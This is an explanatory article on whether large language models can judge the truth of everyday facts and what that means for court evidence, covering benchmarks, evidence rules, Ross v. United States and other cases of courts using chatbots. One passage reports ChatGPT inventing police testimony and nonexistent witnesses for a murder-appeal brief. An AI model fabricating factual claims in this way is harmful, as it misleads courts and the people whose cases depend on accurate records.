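# Can large language models judge whether everyday facts are true, and what does that mean for evidence in court?

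## What does it mean to judge a fact, for a language model and for a court?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Google Gemini, produce text in reply to a question or an instruction. People now ask these chatbots whether ordinary statements are true, and a few judges have done so in published opinions, as in the D.C. Court of Appeals' *Ross v. United States* (2025), an appeal about a dog left in a parked car. Courts also decide whether statements are true, but they follow a procedure in which each side may present evidence and challenge the other's, and a judge or jury then decides whether the evidence is still sufficient.

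### How a language model answers

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), written for judges in England and Wales, defines large language models as systems that learn to predict the next word, or part of a word, from enormous amounts of text. During training, a program compares the model's prediction with the word that came next and adjusts the numbers inside the model to make that word slightly more likely. It does this a vast number of times. When someone types a question, the model computes how likely each possible next word is, adds one of them to the text, and repeats this with the longer text until the answer is complete.

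The model does not look the matter up in that process. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary warns that public chatbots do not answer from authoritative databases, and that the most likely combination of words is not necessarily the most accurate answer. Baker and Hobart (2025), in *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter written for American judges, make the related point that "learning" is generally statistical and depends on data that people select. The answers can still be useful. If thousands of writers mention that parked cars heat up in the sun, the most likely answer to a question about parked cars will probably be correct. But a popular mistake can influence the model's answers just as strongly.

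You can ask a language model a factual question in three ways, and the differences between them matter throughout the debate about courts. The statement that people in Japan normally pay a fee to call an ambulance can serve as an example.

- Answering from memory. The user supplies the statement and nothing else. The model has only what it absorbed in training, which may be old, thin or wrong on Japanese ambulances.
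- Retrieval, or retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A search program first finds documents that seem to bear on the statement, such as a page from a Japanese ministry, and places their text in the model's input. The model then produces its answer with that text in front of it.
- Fine-tuning. Engineers continue the training of a general model on material from one field. Legal fine-tuning uses statutes, judgments and other legal texts. It changes the numbers inside the model, whereas retrieval leaves the model alone and changes what it has to read.

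An engineer can combine retrieval with fine-tuning. Linna and Linna (2025) write in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* that fine-tuning gives a model a firmer grasp of legal vocabulary and style, while retrieval reduces invented answers but doesn't eliminate them. Retrieval is only as good as the search method and the collection of documents it searches. A search that matches wording can miss a document that a lawyer would think important.

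### Claim verification and its scores

Researchers use a task called claim verification to test how well models judge facts. They give the model a statement, with or without documents, and the model assigns the statement a label. They then count how often that label matches a reference label, which they treat as the correct answer.

Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, built a test of this sort from 1,913 claims. They took questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media, collected eleven models' answers, and split each answer into single claims. Each claim is labelled Supported, Refuted or, if the evidence neither supports nor contradicts it, NotEnoughInfo. The ambulance statement, one of these claims, has the reference label Refuted because ambulance users in Japan currently pay nothing. The answers to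 46% of the questions can change over time, so each label holds for a stated date.

Somebody has to decide the reference label for each claim. Some tests take their claims from articles by professional fact-checkers, who have already published a verdict. Others, such as FEVER, an English-language test from 2018, check claims against Wikipedia. Niwa and colleagues paid three professional annotators about $7.50 a claim to label claims from scratch. The annotators could use only websites on a list of 1,397 domains, which included government bodies, universities, newspapers and listed companies. The list left out two fact-checking sites, whose articles might have contained the answer. Two more annotators relabelled 50 claims using the passages that the original annotators had relied on, and all three sets of labels agreed on 94% of them.

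That is good agreement, but it is between people reading approved sources, so a model's score measures how closely it matches careful readers of published material. This is close to measuring whether the model is right about ambulance charges, but it may not be for matters that published sources omit or get wrong.

Scores can also mislead because some labels are much more common than others. Suppose a test has 100 claims, 80 of them true and 20 false. Program A labels every claim true. Program B labels 80 claims true, 70 of them correctly, and 20 claims false, 10 of them correctly. Both programs are right about 80 of the 100 claims, but A identifies none of the false ones.

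Macro F1 is a score designed to expose this. It starts with two proportions for each label. Precision is the share of the claims given that label that deserved it. Recall is the share of the claims deserving that label that received it. The F1 score for the label combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the unweighted average of each label's F1 score, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

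| Program | Correct out of 100 | F1 for "true" | F1 for "false" | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (always "true") | 80 | 0.89 | 0 | 0.44 |
| B | 80 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

Macro F1 runs from 0 to 1, but the score for random guessing depends on the labels. With the three labels that Niwa and colleagues use, random guessing scores about 0.31. A program that always answered Supported would be right on 53% of the claims they scored, but its macro F1 would be only 0.23.

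### How a court finds a fact

Fact-finding is a judge's or jury's work of deciding what happened, as distinct from what the law says. It concerns disputed facts about the particular case, which one party asserts and the other denies. American lawyers call the facts of the particular case "adjudicative facts". The Advisory Committee's notes, printed with the U.S. Code's *Rules of Evidence*, describe them in the words of the law professor Kenneth Davis as "who did what, where, when, how, and with what motive or intent".

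Parties usually establish such a fact by introducing evidence, most often witness testimony. The judge first decides what to admit. Under Rule 401 in the House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025), evidence is relevant if it has any tendency to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. That is a low bar, but other rules exclude some relevant evidence. Judges may exclude it when the danger of unfair prejudice, or of misleading the jury, substantially outweighs its value. Rule 404 generally bars the use of a person's character to prove that the person acted in keeping with it on a particular occasion. Someone estimating probabilities might want to know that a defendant has a violent temper, but a court will usually not let the prosecution argue that this temper makes the defendant more likely to have struck the victim.

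Once one side has introduced evidence, the other may challenge it. Davis, whom the notes in the U.S. Code quote, called rebuttal evidence, cross-examination and argument the "appropriate weapons" against adverse material, and thought the opportunity to use them was the key to a fair trial. The reasoning is partly practical, since experience suggests that testing evidence this way is the best method of resolving disputes about what particular people did.

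A court must decide even when the evidence remains thin or contradictory. Linna and Linna describe the burden of proof as the rules that determine which party bears the consequences when a fact remains unproven. By default, each party must prove its own claims, though there are exceptions, for instance to protect consumers. Some legal systems also separate the duty to produce evidence from the duty to persuade. Under Rule 301 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a presumption in a civil case can require a party to produce evidence to rebut it, but does not shift the burden of persuasion.

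The standard of proof sets how sure the judge or jury must be. In a criminal case, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, or the court must acquit. In most civil cases in common-law countries, such as England and the United States, the judge or jury need only find that the fact is more likely true than not.

Claim verification has no equivalent of these two rules. A fact-checker who cannot tell whether a claim is true may answer NotEnoughInfo, but a court that is equally uncertain must still decide for one side. Claim verification also treats doubt differently. When annotators in the Japanese test disagreed, a Supported or Refuted label overrode NotEnoughInfo, so one annotator who found a supporting passage could outweigh two who found nothing decisive. This is sensible for a test, since one reader may find a page that the others missed, but it would be odd in a criminal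 trial to let one convinced juror outweigh two unconvinced ones.

### What a court may know without evidence

Judicial notice is a court's acceptance of a fact without proof. Federal Rule 201 permits it when a fact is not subject to reasonable dispute, either because people in the court's territory generally know it or because anyone can readily and accurately determine it from sources "whose accuracy cannot reasonably be questioned". Tennessee Courts' *Rule 201* sets the same two grounds. An official weather record is a typical example, and the trial judge in the dog case took notice of one to establish the day's temperature.

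A party who asks in time is entitled to be heard on whether judicial notice is proper. If the judge took notice without warning, the party can still be heard afterwards. In a civil case, the judge must tell the jury to accept the noticed fact as conclusive, but in a criminal case the jury may reject it.

Courts also use a much larger stock of knowledge without any formal step. When a witness to a road accident says "car", everyone in the room takes it to mean a self-propelled automobile, not a railway carriage, and presumably one with four wheels and rubber tyres. Every case uses hundreds or thousands of such unproven facts, according to the Advisory Committee's notes in the U.S. Code, and nobody suggests introducing them all into evidence. Judges and jurors need this knowledge to understand testimony and to draw inferences from it.

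The line between background knowledge and proof is not always clear. The same notes describe two North Carolina cases about an official table of vehicle stopping distances. In the first, the state's supreme court referred to the table in concluding that a driver could not have stopped in time to avoid a child. In the second, it disapproved of a trial judge who had admitted the table into evidence through judicial notice. The committee explains that the court had used the table in the first case to evaluate the evidence, rather than putting it before a jury as a fact of the case. The D.C. Court of Appeals draws a similar line for common sense, which may be applied to evidence but may not replace it.

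### Three kinds of statement

A parked car is enough to separate the kinds of statement that a court deals with.

"Cars heat up in the sun" is a general fact. It isn't about any particular car, many people have written about it, and anyone can check it in published sources or with a thermometer. People can check most statements in claim verification tests this way, though some are about particular companies, officials or events.

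"This car was hot that afternoon" is a fact about the case. The general fact bears on it, but so do the shade, the open windows and the hour, which are probably not in any reference work. The only remaining evidence of that afternoon is what witnesses remember, what cameras recorded and what somebody measured.

"The owner of an animal must give it proper protection from the weather" is a point of law, so the parties do not prove it with witnesses. The trial judge is responsible for finding the applicable law, which Carolina Academic Press' *Judicial Notice of Law* describes as "not subject to proof". Judges may research the law on their own and reject what both parties say about it, which they may not do with disputed facts.

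The statements about cars in general and about this car are both everyday facts, meaning ordinary statements about the world that need no legal knowledge to check. This is easy to forget when a fact is disputed in a legal setting. Linna and Linna argue that because evidence concerns the truth of everyday facts, legal fine-tuning is no help with a question such as where somebody was on a given evening. They also doubt that retrieval helps much. A database of statutes and judgments may contain the right rule about animals in cars, but it will have no information about this particular car.

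A lawyer could instead give the model the witness statements and photographs. That would supply the missing information, but the harder problem is judging whether those sources are reliable. The annotators in the Japanese test worked from sources that somebody had already vetted for reliability. In a trial, the reliability of the sources is often in dispute, and there is no approved list to settle whether a witness is mistaken or lying.

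Evidential truth is the truth of a disputed fact as established by evidence that is before the court and open to challenge. Courts still seek truth in the ordinary sense, and Rule 102 of the Federal Rules of Evidence names "ascertaining the truth" as one of the rules' ends, alongside a just determination. But a fact can be true without being proven in court. If the car was dangerously hot but nobody can prove it, a court that acquits its owner has followed its rules correctly. Likewise, even if most cars parked in such weather are probably hot, it may still be unproven that this one was.

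Some skill with general facts should arguably carry over to disputed facts in a particular case. Deciding whether a piece of evidence makes a fact more probable takes knowledge of how the world usually works, and a model that knew nothing about heat, shade and dogs could infer little from the testimony. But fact-finding also requires judging whether a particular witness is reliable, noticing what the evidence leaves out, and recognising when it falls short of the standard of proof. Answering every general question about hot cars correctly would not show that a model can do any of these.

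## What happened when judges asked a chatbot about an everyday fact?

In *Ross v. United States*, judges on both sides of the decision asked ChatGPT everyday questions and printed its answers. They disagreed about what the answers were worth, and none of them based the outcome on one. Eight months earlier, a Dutch judge had used ChatGPT's answers to similar questions to help calculate damages in a dispute between neighbours about solar panels.

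### The evidence about the dog

On 4 September 2023 Niya Ross left her dog, Cinnamon, in a parked car in Washington, D.C., with all four windows open three to five inches. The temperature outside reached 98°F (37°C). A passer-by heard constant barking, shouted for the owner and then called the city's helpline. Firefighters forced a window further down and let the dog out 35 to 40 minutes after Ross left. Ross came back about 45 minutes after the rescue, so without it Cinnamon would have spent an hour and twenty minutes in the car.

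The most important witness was Aristides Torres, an animal control officer who arrived shortly after the rescue. Torres had answered more than fifty calls about dogs in cars over eight years. Torres testified that Cinnamon "looked fine" and did not appear to be in distress, but also that a longer stay "could definitely have been fatal". No witness gave a temperature for the inside of the car. The trial judge, who sat without a jury, convicted Ross of misdemeanour cruelty to animals and said that nobody needed an expert to reach that conclusion.

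The D.C. Court of Appeals reversed the conviction by two votes to one and ordered an acquittal. On appeal, the judges had to view the evidence in the light most favourable to the prosecution and ask whether any rational fact-finder could have found each part of the offence proved beyond a reasonable doubt. All three accepted that leaving a dog in a hot car is unwise, but they disagreed about whether the evidence, combined with common sense, was enough to prove a crime.

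### "This dog on this occasion"

Judge Shanker's majority opinion relies on *Jordan v. United States*, a 1970 case about a German shepherd left out in the cold. The court reversed the conviction in that case because no testimony showed that the shelter provided to "this dog on this occasion" would cause it to suffer. The majority decided that evidence about dogs in general was not enough in Cinnamon's case either. The trial record supported the conclusion that some dogs would suffer after some time in a hot car, but it did not show how hot this car was inside or whether Cinnamon had any symptoms of overheating.

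The prosecution asked the court to fill both gaps with common sense. The majority agreed that fact-finders may use common sense to draw inferences, but this one held only if nothing had kept the car cooler than usual. Police video seemed to show the car in the shade. The windows were open, and after about forty minutes inside, the dog had no symptoms that Torres recognised as distress. The prosecution cited the barking as a sign of distress, while Ross attributed it to separation anxiety. The majority saw no way to choose between the two explanations, because neither it nor the trial court could interpret the barking and no witness had claimed to.

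Judge Deahl, who dissented, thought the video showed the sun shining straight at the windscreen, with only a little shade from a nearby tree. Deahl also thought the dog's condition at the rescue revealed little about the danger, because less than half of Ross's absence had passed. Torres had testified that a longer stay could have killed the dog, and Ross's lawyer did not challenge that opinion in cross-examination. The majority answered that Torres never specified how much longer would have been dangerous, or at what temperature, and that "could be" is not enough for a criminal conviction.

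The majority and Deahl also disagreed about how far common sense can go. Deahl pointed out that the cruelty statute requires an "animal", yet nobody at the trial had proved that a dog is one or thought it necessary. Some facts are therefore obvious enough to need no proof, and the judge must decide whether the disputed fact is one of them. Deahl thought that evidence should override common knowledge when the two conflict, but Ross had offered no such evidence. The majority objected that this would leave the defendant to disprove an assumption, when a criminal defendant need not prove anything. Deahl replied that prosecutors need not rule out every imaginable innocent explanation.

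### The dissent's two questions

To examine this claim about common knowledge, Deahl first asked ChatGPT whether it was harmful to leave a dog for an hour and twenty minutes in a car with the windows down a few inches when it was 98 degrees outside. ChatGPT's answer began with "Yes" and called the conditions "very harmful". It added that the inside of a car could pass 120°F (49°C) within minutes on such a day, which could cause heatstroke or death. Deahl's three law clerks each asked ChatGPT the same question. The wording varied slightly, but every answer began with an unequivocal yes.

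The second question, based on the facts of *Jordan*, was whether it was harmful to leave a German shepherd outside for five hours at 25°F (−4°C). ChatGPT's answer was much longer than its first and amounted to "it depends". It listed the dog's health, age, coat, activity and access to shelter as factors. It also listed the duration, although the question already included it.

In legal terms, Deahl took the first answer to mean that harm to a dog in the hot car was very likely beyond a reasonable doubt, and the second to mean that nobody could say the same about the German shepherd. This matched Deahl's common sense and the result in *Jordan*. Comparing the two cases was a sensible precaution, because a chatbot that answered "yes, very harmful" to every question about dogs and weather would have been useless. But Deahl compared only two cases, and already knew which answer would fit the argument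 in each.

Deahl wrote that ChatGPT is "definitely not" a good proxy for what people commonly know, because it can answer questions that most people can't, such as naming niobium as the forty-first element in the periodic table. Deahl argued only that if a belief is true, that is at least a point in favour of its being common knowledge, and if it is false, that is a far stronger point against. On this view, a correct answer from ChatGPT removes one objection to treating the danger as common knowledge, but doesn't show that most people know about it.

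That reasoning is sound, but it depends on ChatGPT's answer being correct, which the exchange could not establish. Four people getting the same answer from the same system is weak confirmation, because a mistake in the model would probably appear in all four answers. The question also left out the facts that divided the court, including the shade, the lack of distress after forty minutes, and anything about Cinnamon herself. ChatGPT therefore confirmed only that leaving dogs in hot cars is generally dangerous, which the majority had never denied.

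Deahl described the exchange as "color commentary" and wrote that an opinion with precedential force would have needed a closer look at the value and dangers of using AI. For that discussion, he refers readers of his dissent to a judge's separate opinion in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*, a 2024 case about the meaning of a word.

### The Dodge Intrepid

The majority replied in a footnote with a question of its own. In *Long v. United States* (2017), the same court had considered a stolen ten-year-old Dodge Intrepid. The car ran, was fairly clean and had no serious dents. The felony charge required the car to be worth at least $1,000, and the court held that a jury could not find this beyond a reasonable doubt without evidence of the car's mileage, maintenance history or market price.

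The majority asked ChatGPT what a clean, working 2002 Intrepid without significant dents would have been worth in 2012. ChatGPT answered that it was probably worth between $3,000 and $5,000, depending on factors such as mileage and location. Even the lower figure was three times the amount the court had found unproven. If a confident answer from ChatGPT were enough to make a fact obvious, the court would have decided *Long* the other way.

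Deahl replied that the majority had asked the wrong question. ChatGPT had only described the range as likely, and it had mentioned some of the same uncertainties that the court relied on in *Long*. Deahl instead asked whether one could say "beyond a reasonable doubt" that the car was worth more than $1,000. According to Deahl's paraphrase, ChatGPT answered that the car was likely worth more, but that whether this was beyond a reasonable doubt depended on its condition, mileage and location, and on the market. When Deahl added the same phrase to the question about the hot car, ChatGPT still answered yes.

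The exchange partly supports the dissent, because once the question asked about certainty, ChatGPT's answers matched the court's two earlier decisions and distinguished the Intrepid from the hot car. But it also supports the majority's caution, because the wording of the question greatly affected how strong the case appeared. With no new information about the car, one judge could have quoted ChatGPT's price range to show that the value was obvious, and another could have quoted its later answer to show that it was doubtful. Deahl also chose the second wording after reading the first answer and knowing how *Long* had ended. A judge deciding a new case would not have a known outcome to guide the wording.

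Adding "beyond a reasonable doubt" to a question doesn't give the model a juror's task either, because a juror applies that standard to the testimony and exhibits at a trial. ChatGPT was given a single sentence about a car or a dog, so the phrase could only change how cautiously it judged a general description.

### Web pages the majority would not rely on

The majority also looked up facts on the web. The US Department of Energy said the air under trees can be up to 25°F cooler than the air above nearby blacktop. If so, the majority reasoned, the inside of the shaded car might have been only 73°F (23°C). The prosecution had argued that Cinnamon's thick fur held in heat, but the American Kennel Club said many thick-coated dogs have a double coat that helps keep them cool. The club also listed barking as a sign of separation anxiety, and a British animal charity did not include it among the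 symptoms of heatstroke.

All of this favoured Ross, but the majority expressly declined to rely on the pages because "adversarial testing at trial could well have debunked them". It cited them only to show that seemingly obvious assumptions can be wrong, and that a verdict based on such assumptions is more likely to be wrong.

The 73°F figure shows why testing matters. The Department of Energy page compared the air beneath a tree with the air above blacktop, but the court needed to know about the air inside a parked car, which sunlight through the glass can make much hotter than the street. Deahl similarly objected from everyday experience that nobody opens the door of a car parked on a hot street and feels a cool breeze, however much shade there was. An expert witness could probably have settled the matter quickly, but none had testified and the trial was over.

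The majority therefore treated outside material consistently. It would not let a government website or ChatGPT fill a gap in the evidence, although the website at least had a named publisher and a fixed text that a lawyer could dispute. Its approach still disadvantages the prosecution. Pages that a judge finds after the trial may make a doubt seem more reasonable, even if the judge says the decision does not rely on them, and the prosecution has no witness present to answer them.

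Judge Howard, who joined the majority, wrote a short concurrence about courts' use of AI. Howard's main concern was confidentiality. A judge who uploads the parties' briefs to a chatbot that trains on its users' data might reveal who is hearing the case before the court announces it, or leak part of a draft decision. Howard saw no such risk in these general questions, and approved of how both colleagues had considered the answers without letting ChatGPT make the decision. Howard also mentioned bias and judges' duty of competence, but did not discuss whether the parties should have had a chance to comment on ChatGPT's answers.

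### The Dutch solar panels

The District Court of Gelderland issued the Dutch judgment on 7 June 2024. A homeowner claimed that a neighbour's roof extension had made his solar panels 77% less profitable. Van Duin and Rietveld (2025) report in *Generatieve AI en de civiele rechter* that the judge openly stated he had used ChatGPT in estimating the damage. They knew of no earlier Dutch judgment that had referred to ChatGPT in this way.

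The judge used ChatGPT for at least three facts. The first was the average lifespan of solar panels installed in 2009. Relying partly on ChatGPT, he estimated 25 to 30 years and adopted the midpoint, 27.5 years. The second was the average price of a kilowatt-hour of electricity. The third, which most news coverage left out, was that damaged insulation material was no longer usable.

The state of the insulation is a fact about the case, unlike lifespans and electricity prices, which are general facts. Whether a damaged piece is still usable depends at least partly on how badly it is damaged, and ChatGPT had never seen the piece. The majority in *Ross* found the same gap between what usually happens to dogs in hot cars and what happened to Cinnamon.

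The judge had more freedom than a criminal court would have. flib.nl's *Judge uses ChatGPT*, an article from a Dutch law firm, explains that the parties' information was not enough to determine the loss accurately, so he estimated it under Article 6:97 of the Dutch Civil Code. Using an average lifespan in such an estimate is reasonable, because nobody can know in advance when a particular set of panels will fail. A range of 25 to 30 years is also typical for solar panels.

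Critics were mostly concerned about where the figures came from. According to Dutch News' *Dutch judge uses ChatGPT to help reach a verdict* (2024), technology and legal experts doubted whether the judge had acted responsibly. In DutchReview's *A Dutch judge used ChatGPT to help reach a verdict*, the AI specialist Henk van Ess called it "indefensible" to base an award even partly on a "language computer". A court spokesman replied that ChatGPT had been only one of several sources and had not determined the result, Dutch News reported.

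That reply is plausible, but the panels' lifespan could still have changed the award considerably. Jacobs's *Dutch judge uses ChatGPT as information source for verdict* describes the case as a claim for compensation for the panels' lower efficiency, a loss that continues for as long as the panels would have worked. Panels from 2009 would stop working in 2034 if they lasted 25 years, or in 2039 if they lasted 30, which is about ten or fifteen years after the judgment. If the judge multiplied a yearly loss by the years remaining, the longer lifespan would make the future part of the award about 50% larger. How much ChatGPT contributed to this difference depends on whether the other sources gave the same range.

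The procedural objection is more serious. The Dutch Supreme Court requires judges who estimate damages to give the parties enough opportunity to comment on the information used. Flib.nl's account suggests that the judge consulted ChatGPT after the hearing, while preparing the judgment, so the neighbours may not have seen the figures until he had decided the case. Dutch courts already required judges who found information on the internet to tell the parties and ask for a response. According to flib.nl, the prevailing view among lawyers was that the same rule should apply to ChatGPT.

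Van Duin and Rietveld think this comparison fails. When a judge finds a web page, the parties can read it, see who published it and argue that it is wrong or out of date. ChatGPT's answer is not an original source that they can check, and in June 2024 the chatbot could not search the web. So asking the parties to comment on the answer is of little use, especially if they don't know which version of ChatGPT the judge used or what the judge asked. Van Duin and Rietveld conclude that a chatbot is by definition unsuitable for investigating facts, even when it lists sources, because it forms sentences from statistical patterns.

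They are right that the parties can't usefully cross-examine a paragraph of generated text. But hearing the parties would still have helped with the solar panels. If the judge had said he was considering a lifespan of 27.5 years, the claimant could have produced the manufacturer's warranty, and the neighbour could have asked an installer how long such panels last. Neither would have needed to know how ChatGPT got the number. For the insulation, somebody could have brought photographs.

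### When parties and experts use the chatbot

In a later case before another Dutch court, a company called UMS used a ChatGPT analysis to argue that a business plan it had bought from AIH was deficient and that it should not have to pay. VATupdate's *Judge dismisses ChatGPT analysis as evidence of breach of contract* (2026) reports that the judge disregarded the analysis and upheld AIH's claim in full. UMS's lawyer had not provided the prompt (the instruction given to the chatbot) or explained the "temperature", a setting that controls how random the choice of each word is. The lawyer also admitted that ChatGPT had analysed an incomplete draft, not the final plan.

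The last of these defects would have been enough on its own, because an analysis of the wrong document proves little about the right one, no matter who wrote the analysis. The other two concern whether anyone can check the result. A similar complaint applies to the solar-panel judgment if the neighbours never learned what the judge had typed.

In a Texas trial in 2026, lawyers did obtain the prompts. The case arose from a 2020 explosion that killed three people at Watson Grinding, a Houston factory. The plaintiffs claimed the manufacturer 3M had failed to service the factory's gas detection system properly. 3M blamed Watson Grinding and hired an engineering consultant, Autenrieth, to write an expert report. According to Plagiarism Today's *Expert Witness Caught Using AI to Write Report* (2026), he charged $475 an hour and earned $90,000 for the thirty-page report.

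During discovery, when each side can demand documents from the other before trial, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers noticed a five-page "citation overlay" that looked like a chatbot's work. The lawyers interrupted Autenrieth's deposition, his sworn pretrial questioning, for three hours to collect his 350 pages of ChatGPT logs. Koebler (2026), in *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault*, reports that Autenrieth had asked for "an exceptional expert witness report" defending 3M's standard of care. In another prompt, he told ChatGPT to "show how 3M is 0% at fault for the explosion at Watson Grinding".

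The plaintiffs then called 3M's own expert to the stand. They claimed that ChatGPT had produced more than 80% of the report, according to CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* (2026). Irish Legal News' *Expert witness' exposed ChatGPT prompts highlight risk of AI use* reports that the expert admitted that most of it came from ChatGPT but stood by his qualifications. The jury awarded $61.5 million to 24 survivors and found 3M 30% responsible, according to Arnold & Itkin's *Harris County Jury Awards $61.5 Million to Survivors of Watson Grinding Explosion* (2026), a press release from the plaintiffs' law firm. These sources do not establish how much the ChatGPT logs influenced the jury, which also heard the rest of the case against 3M.

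Unlike the judges, Autenrieth told the chatbot what to conclude and asked for a report that supported it, so the report was hardly independent evidence that the conclusion was true. When Deahl asked whether something was harmful, the chatbot could have said no. An expert can write a biased report without a chatbot, but Autenrieth's prompts gave the plaintiffs a written record of the bias, which cross-examination alone might not have revealed.

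Using a chatbot does not automatically discredit an expert. In a product liability case in a federal court in New York, an expert finished his report on an axe, then asked ChatGPT about the best way to attach a hammer head to a handle. The answer agreed with his opinion. The defendant tried to exclude his testimony, but the judge refused after a hearing on its reliability. According to Winston & Strawn's *EDNY allows experts use of ChatGPT to confirm alternative design*, the judge saw "little risk" that ChatGPT had impaired the expert's judgment, because the expert had based the report on decades of experience in manufacturing and engineering.

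A judge in a trust dispute was less forgiving of an expert who had cross-checked his calculations with another chatbot, Microsoft Copilot. The expert had to estimate how much a beneficiary lost because the trustee sold a property in the Bahamas in 2022 instead of 2008. The judge found parts of his testimony "entirely speculative" and criticised his use of Copilot, according to AICPA & CIMA, a body representing accountants. Both experts said they had used a chatbot to check their own work, so that explanation was not enough by itself. The axe expert also had an independent basis for his opinion, which the judge in his case found convincing.

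Chatbots have also supplied courts with false information about the facts of a case. In September 2026 the New Mexico Supreme Court fined a defence lawyer, Stephen Aarons, and held him in contempt over his brief in a murder appeal. Scarcella (2026) reports in *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal* that Aarons had prepared the brief with ChatGPT, and that it contained made-up police testimony and witnesses who did not exist. Testimony may appear only in the record of the trial where it was given, but a model without that record can still produce text that reads like testimony.

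### Who asked, and who could respond

The cases differ most in whether anyone could challenge the chatbot's answer before it affected the decision.

| Case | Who used the chatbot | Could the other side respond first? | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ross* | Judges in the majority and the dissent | The opinions mention no opportunity | None; the majority relied on the lack of evidence |
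| Gelderland solar panels | The judge | Apparently not | Helped set the damages; the court called it not decisive |
| AIH against UMS | A party | Yes | The judge disregarded it |
| Watson Grinding | 3M's expert | Yes, with the full logs | Unknown |
| New York axe case | A party's expert | Yes, at a hearing | The judge allowed the expert to testify |

In the three cases where a party or an expert used the chatbot, the ordinary rules let the other side ask for the prompts, question the person who had typed them, and argue that the judge should ignore the answer. When the judge types the question, the parties may not find out until they read the judgment. They can then appeal if the law allows it and the amount at stake justifies the cost.

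In *Ross*, having several judges on the appeal court was a partial substitute. Deahl printed the questions and most of the important answers, so the majority could test his method on the Intrepid and he could test the majority's question. Their tests showed that the wording of a question affected the answer, which neither side would have shown by asking once. The judge in Gelderland had no colleague writing a dissent, and his use of ChatGPT was also the one that contributed figures to an award.

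## How often are models right about real-world claims, and do they know when they are not?

The best models answer easy questions correctly almost every time. They do much worse on disputed claims, partly because the people who check those claims don't always agree. Models tend to report high confidence in both cases, so a model's confidence in an answer is weak evidence that the answer is right.

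### Easy questions, asked many times

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam. The researchers, who work at Google, kept a question only if at least one of several recent models had got it wrong in four tries. They also had four people attempt each original question with pen and paper, and dropped it if fewer than three succeeded. On the questions that remained, the people were right 91% of the time.

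The questions come in families of four, an original and three close variants with different names, order or layout. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then applied a stricter test, in which a model passed a family only if it answered each of the four versions correctly four times out of four. The same five models passed 86% of the families on average.

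If mistakes fell at random, a model that was right 97% of the time would give sixteen correct answers in a row only about 61% of the time. The actual figure is higher, which means that the mistakes cluster on certain questions and the model gets most others right however often someone asks. Repeating a question will therefore reveal only the mistakes that the model doesn't make every time.

The exam measures reliability more than knowledge. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and most of the text questions involve counting, sorting or following instructions. Only 12 of the 544 questions test whether a model recognises that something didn't happen or doesn't exist.

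### Questions with one short answer

Trivia questions test factual knowledge more directly. OpenAI released a set called SimpleQA in late 2024, but some of its reference answers were wrong and it had too many questions on certain topics. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) is a corrected set of 1,000 questions that models must answer from memory.

A grading program marks each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted. The score, again called F1, combines the share of all questions that the model answered correctly with the share of its attempts that were correct. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on the further training of leading models, describes the aim as making abstention "neither free nor fatal". Suppose one model attempts all 100 questions and gets 60 right, for a score of 0.60. Another attempts only 60 of them and gets 54 right, for a score of 0.68. The second model gives fewer correct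 answers but scores higher because it gives only 6 wrong ones, compared with 40 for the first.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, December 2025) reports scores for 15 models. The models answered 2,104 questions from memory and a separate set with a search tool.

| Model | Correct from memory | Correct with search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76% | 84% |
| Grok 4 | 59% | 75% |
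| GPT-5 | 56% | 78% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 31% | 73% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16% | 68% |

The 15 models scored between 16% and 76% when answering from memory and between 60% and 84% with search, so the choice of model mattered much less with search. The two sets contain different questions, so the difference between the columns isn't an exact measure of what search adds.

These figures are not error rates for ordinary questions, because the researchers chose the less common topics that users ask about and, for the memory test, kept questions that a group of open models had found difficult. Every answer in that test appears in Wikipedia, so the models had probably encountered it in training. Plain accuracy gives no credit for declining to answer, so a cautious model can score no better than one that guesses wrongly. Google built the test on which its own model scored highest. The scores are a year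 old, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since.

### Claims that fact-checkers have judged

Fact-checkers usually choose claims that some people have spread and others doubt. *Scaling Truth* (Qazi, Khan and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 5,000 such claims from 2009 to 2023, in 47 languages, which 174 fact-checking organisations had already judged. It included only claims rated true or false, leaving out those with intermediate ratings such as "misleading".

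The models, which OpenAI, Meta and Mistral released in 2023 and 2024, answered from memory. Most prompts were ordinary questions, such as "Is this true?", in the language of the claim. Two people sorted each reply as true, false or other. A reply containing "probably" or "partly" counted as other.

The researchers reported three main figures for each model. The certainty rate is the share of claims on which the model gave a definite verdict. Selective accuracy is the share of those verdicts that were correct. Abstention-friendly accuracy is the share of all claims that the model either judged correctly or gave no verdict on. GPT-4o's selective accuracy reached 89%, but its certainty rate could be below 40%. Llama-2 7B, a much smaller model, had a certainty rate of up to 88% and a selective accuracy of about 60%. For 100 claims, figures like these would give roughly the following results.

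| Model | Correct verdicts | Wrong verdicts | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious, like GPT-4o | 36 | 4 | 60 |
| Decisive, like Llama-2 7B | 53 | 35 | 12 |

Which model is better depends on how serious a wrong verdict would be. Abstention-friendly accuracy, which does not count abstentions as errors, would be 96% for the cautious model and 65% for the decisive one. This measure suits legal or medical uses, where a confident mistake may do serious harm, but a model that never gave a verdict would score 100%.

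Qazi and colleagues compare the pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which less competent people overestimate their ability. The comparison is loose, because a hedged reply may reflect how a company trained its chatbot to handle sensitive topics as well as the model's uncertainty. The trade-off also isn't fixed. OpenAI's o1-preview, which works through a problem before answering, gave a verdict on 72% of the claims and was right on 84% of those, but it cost about $89 per thousand claims, forty times as much as GPT-4o.

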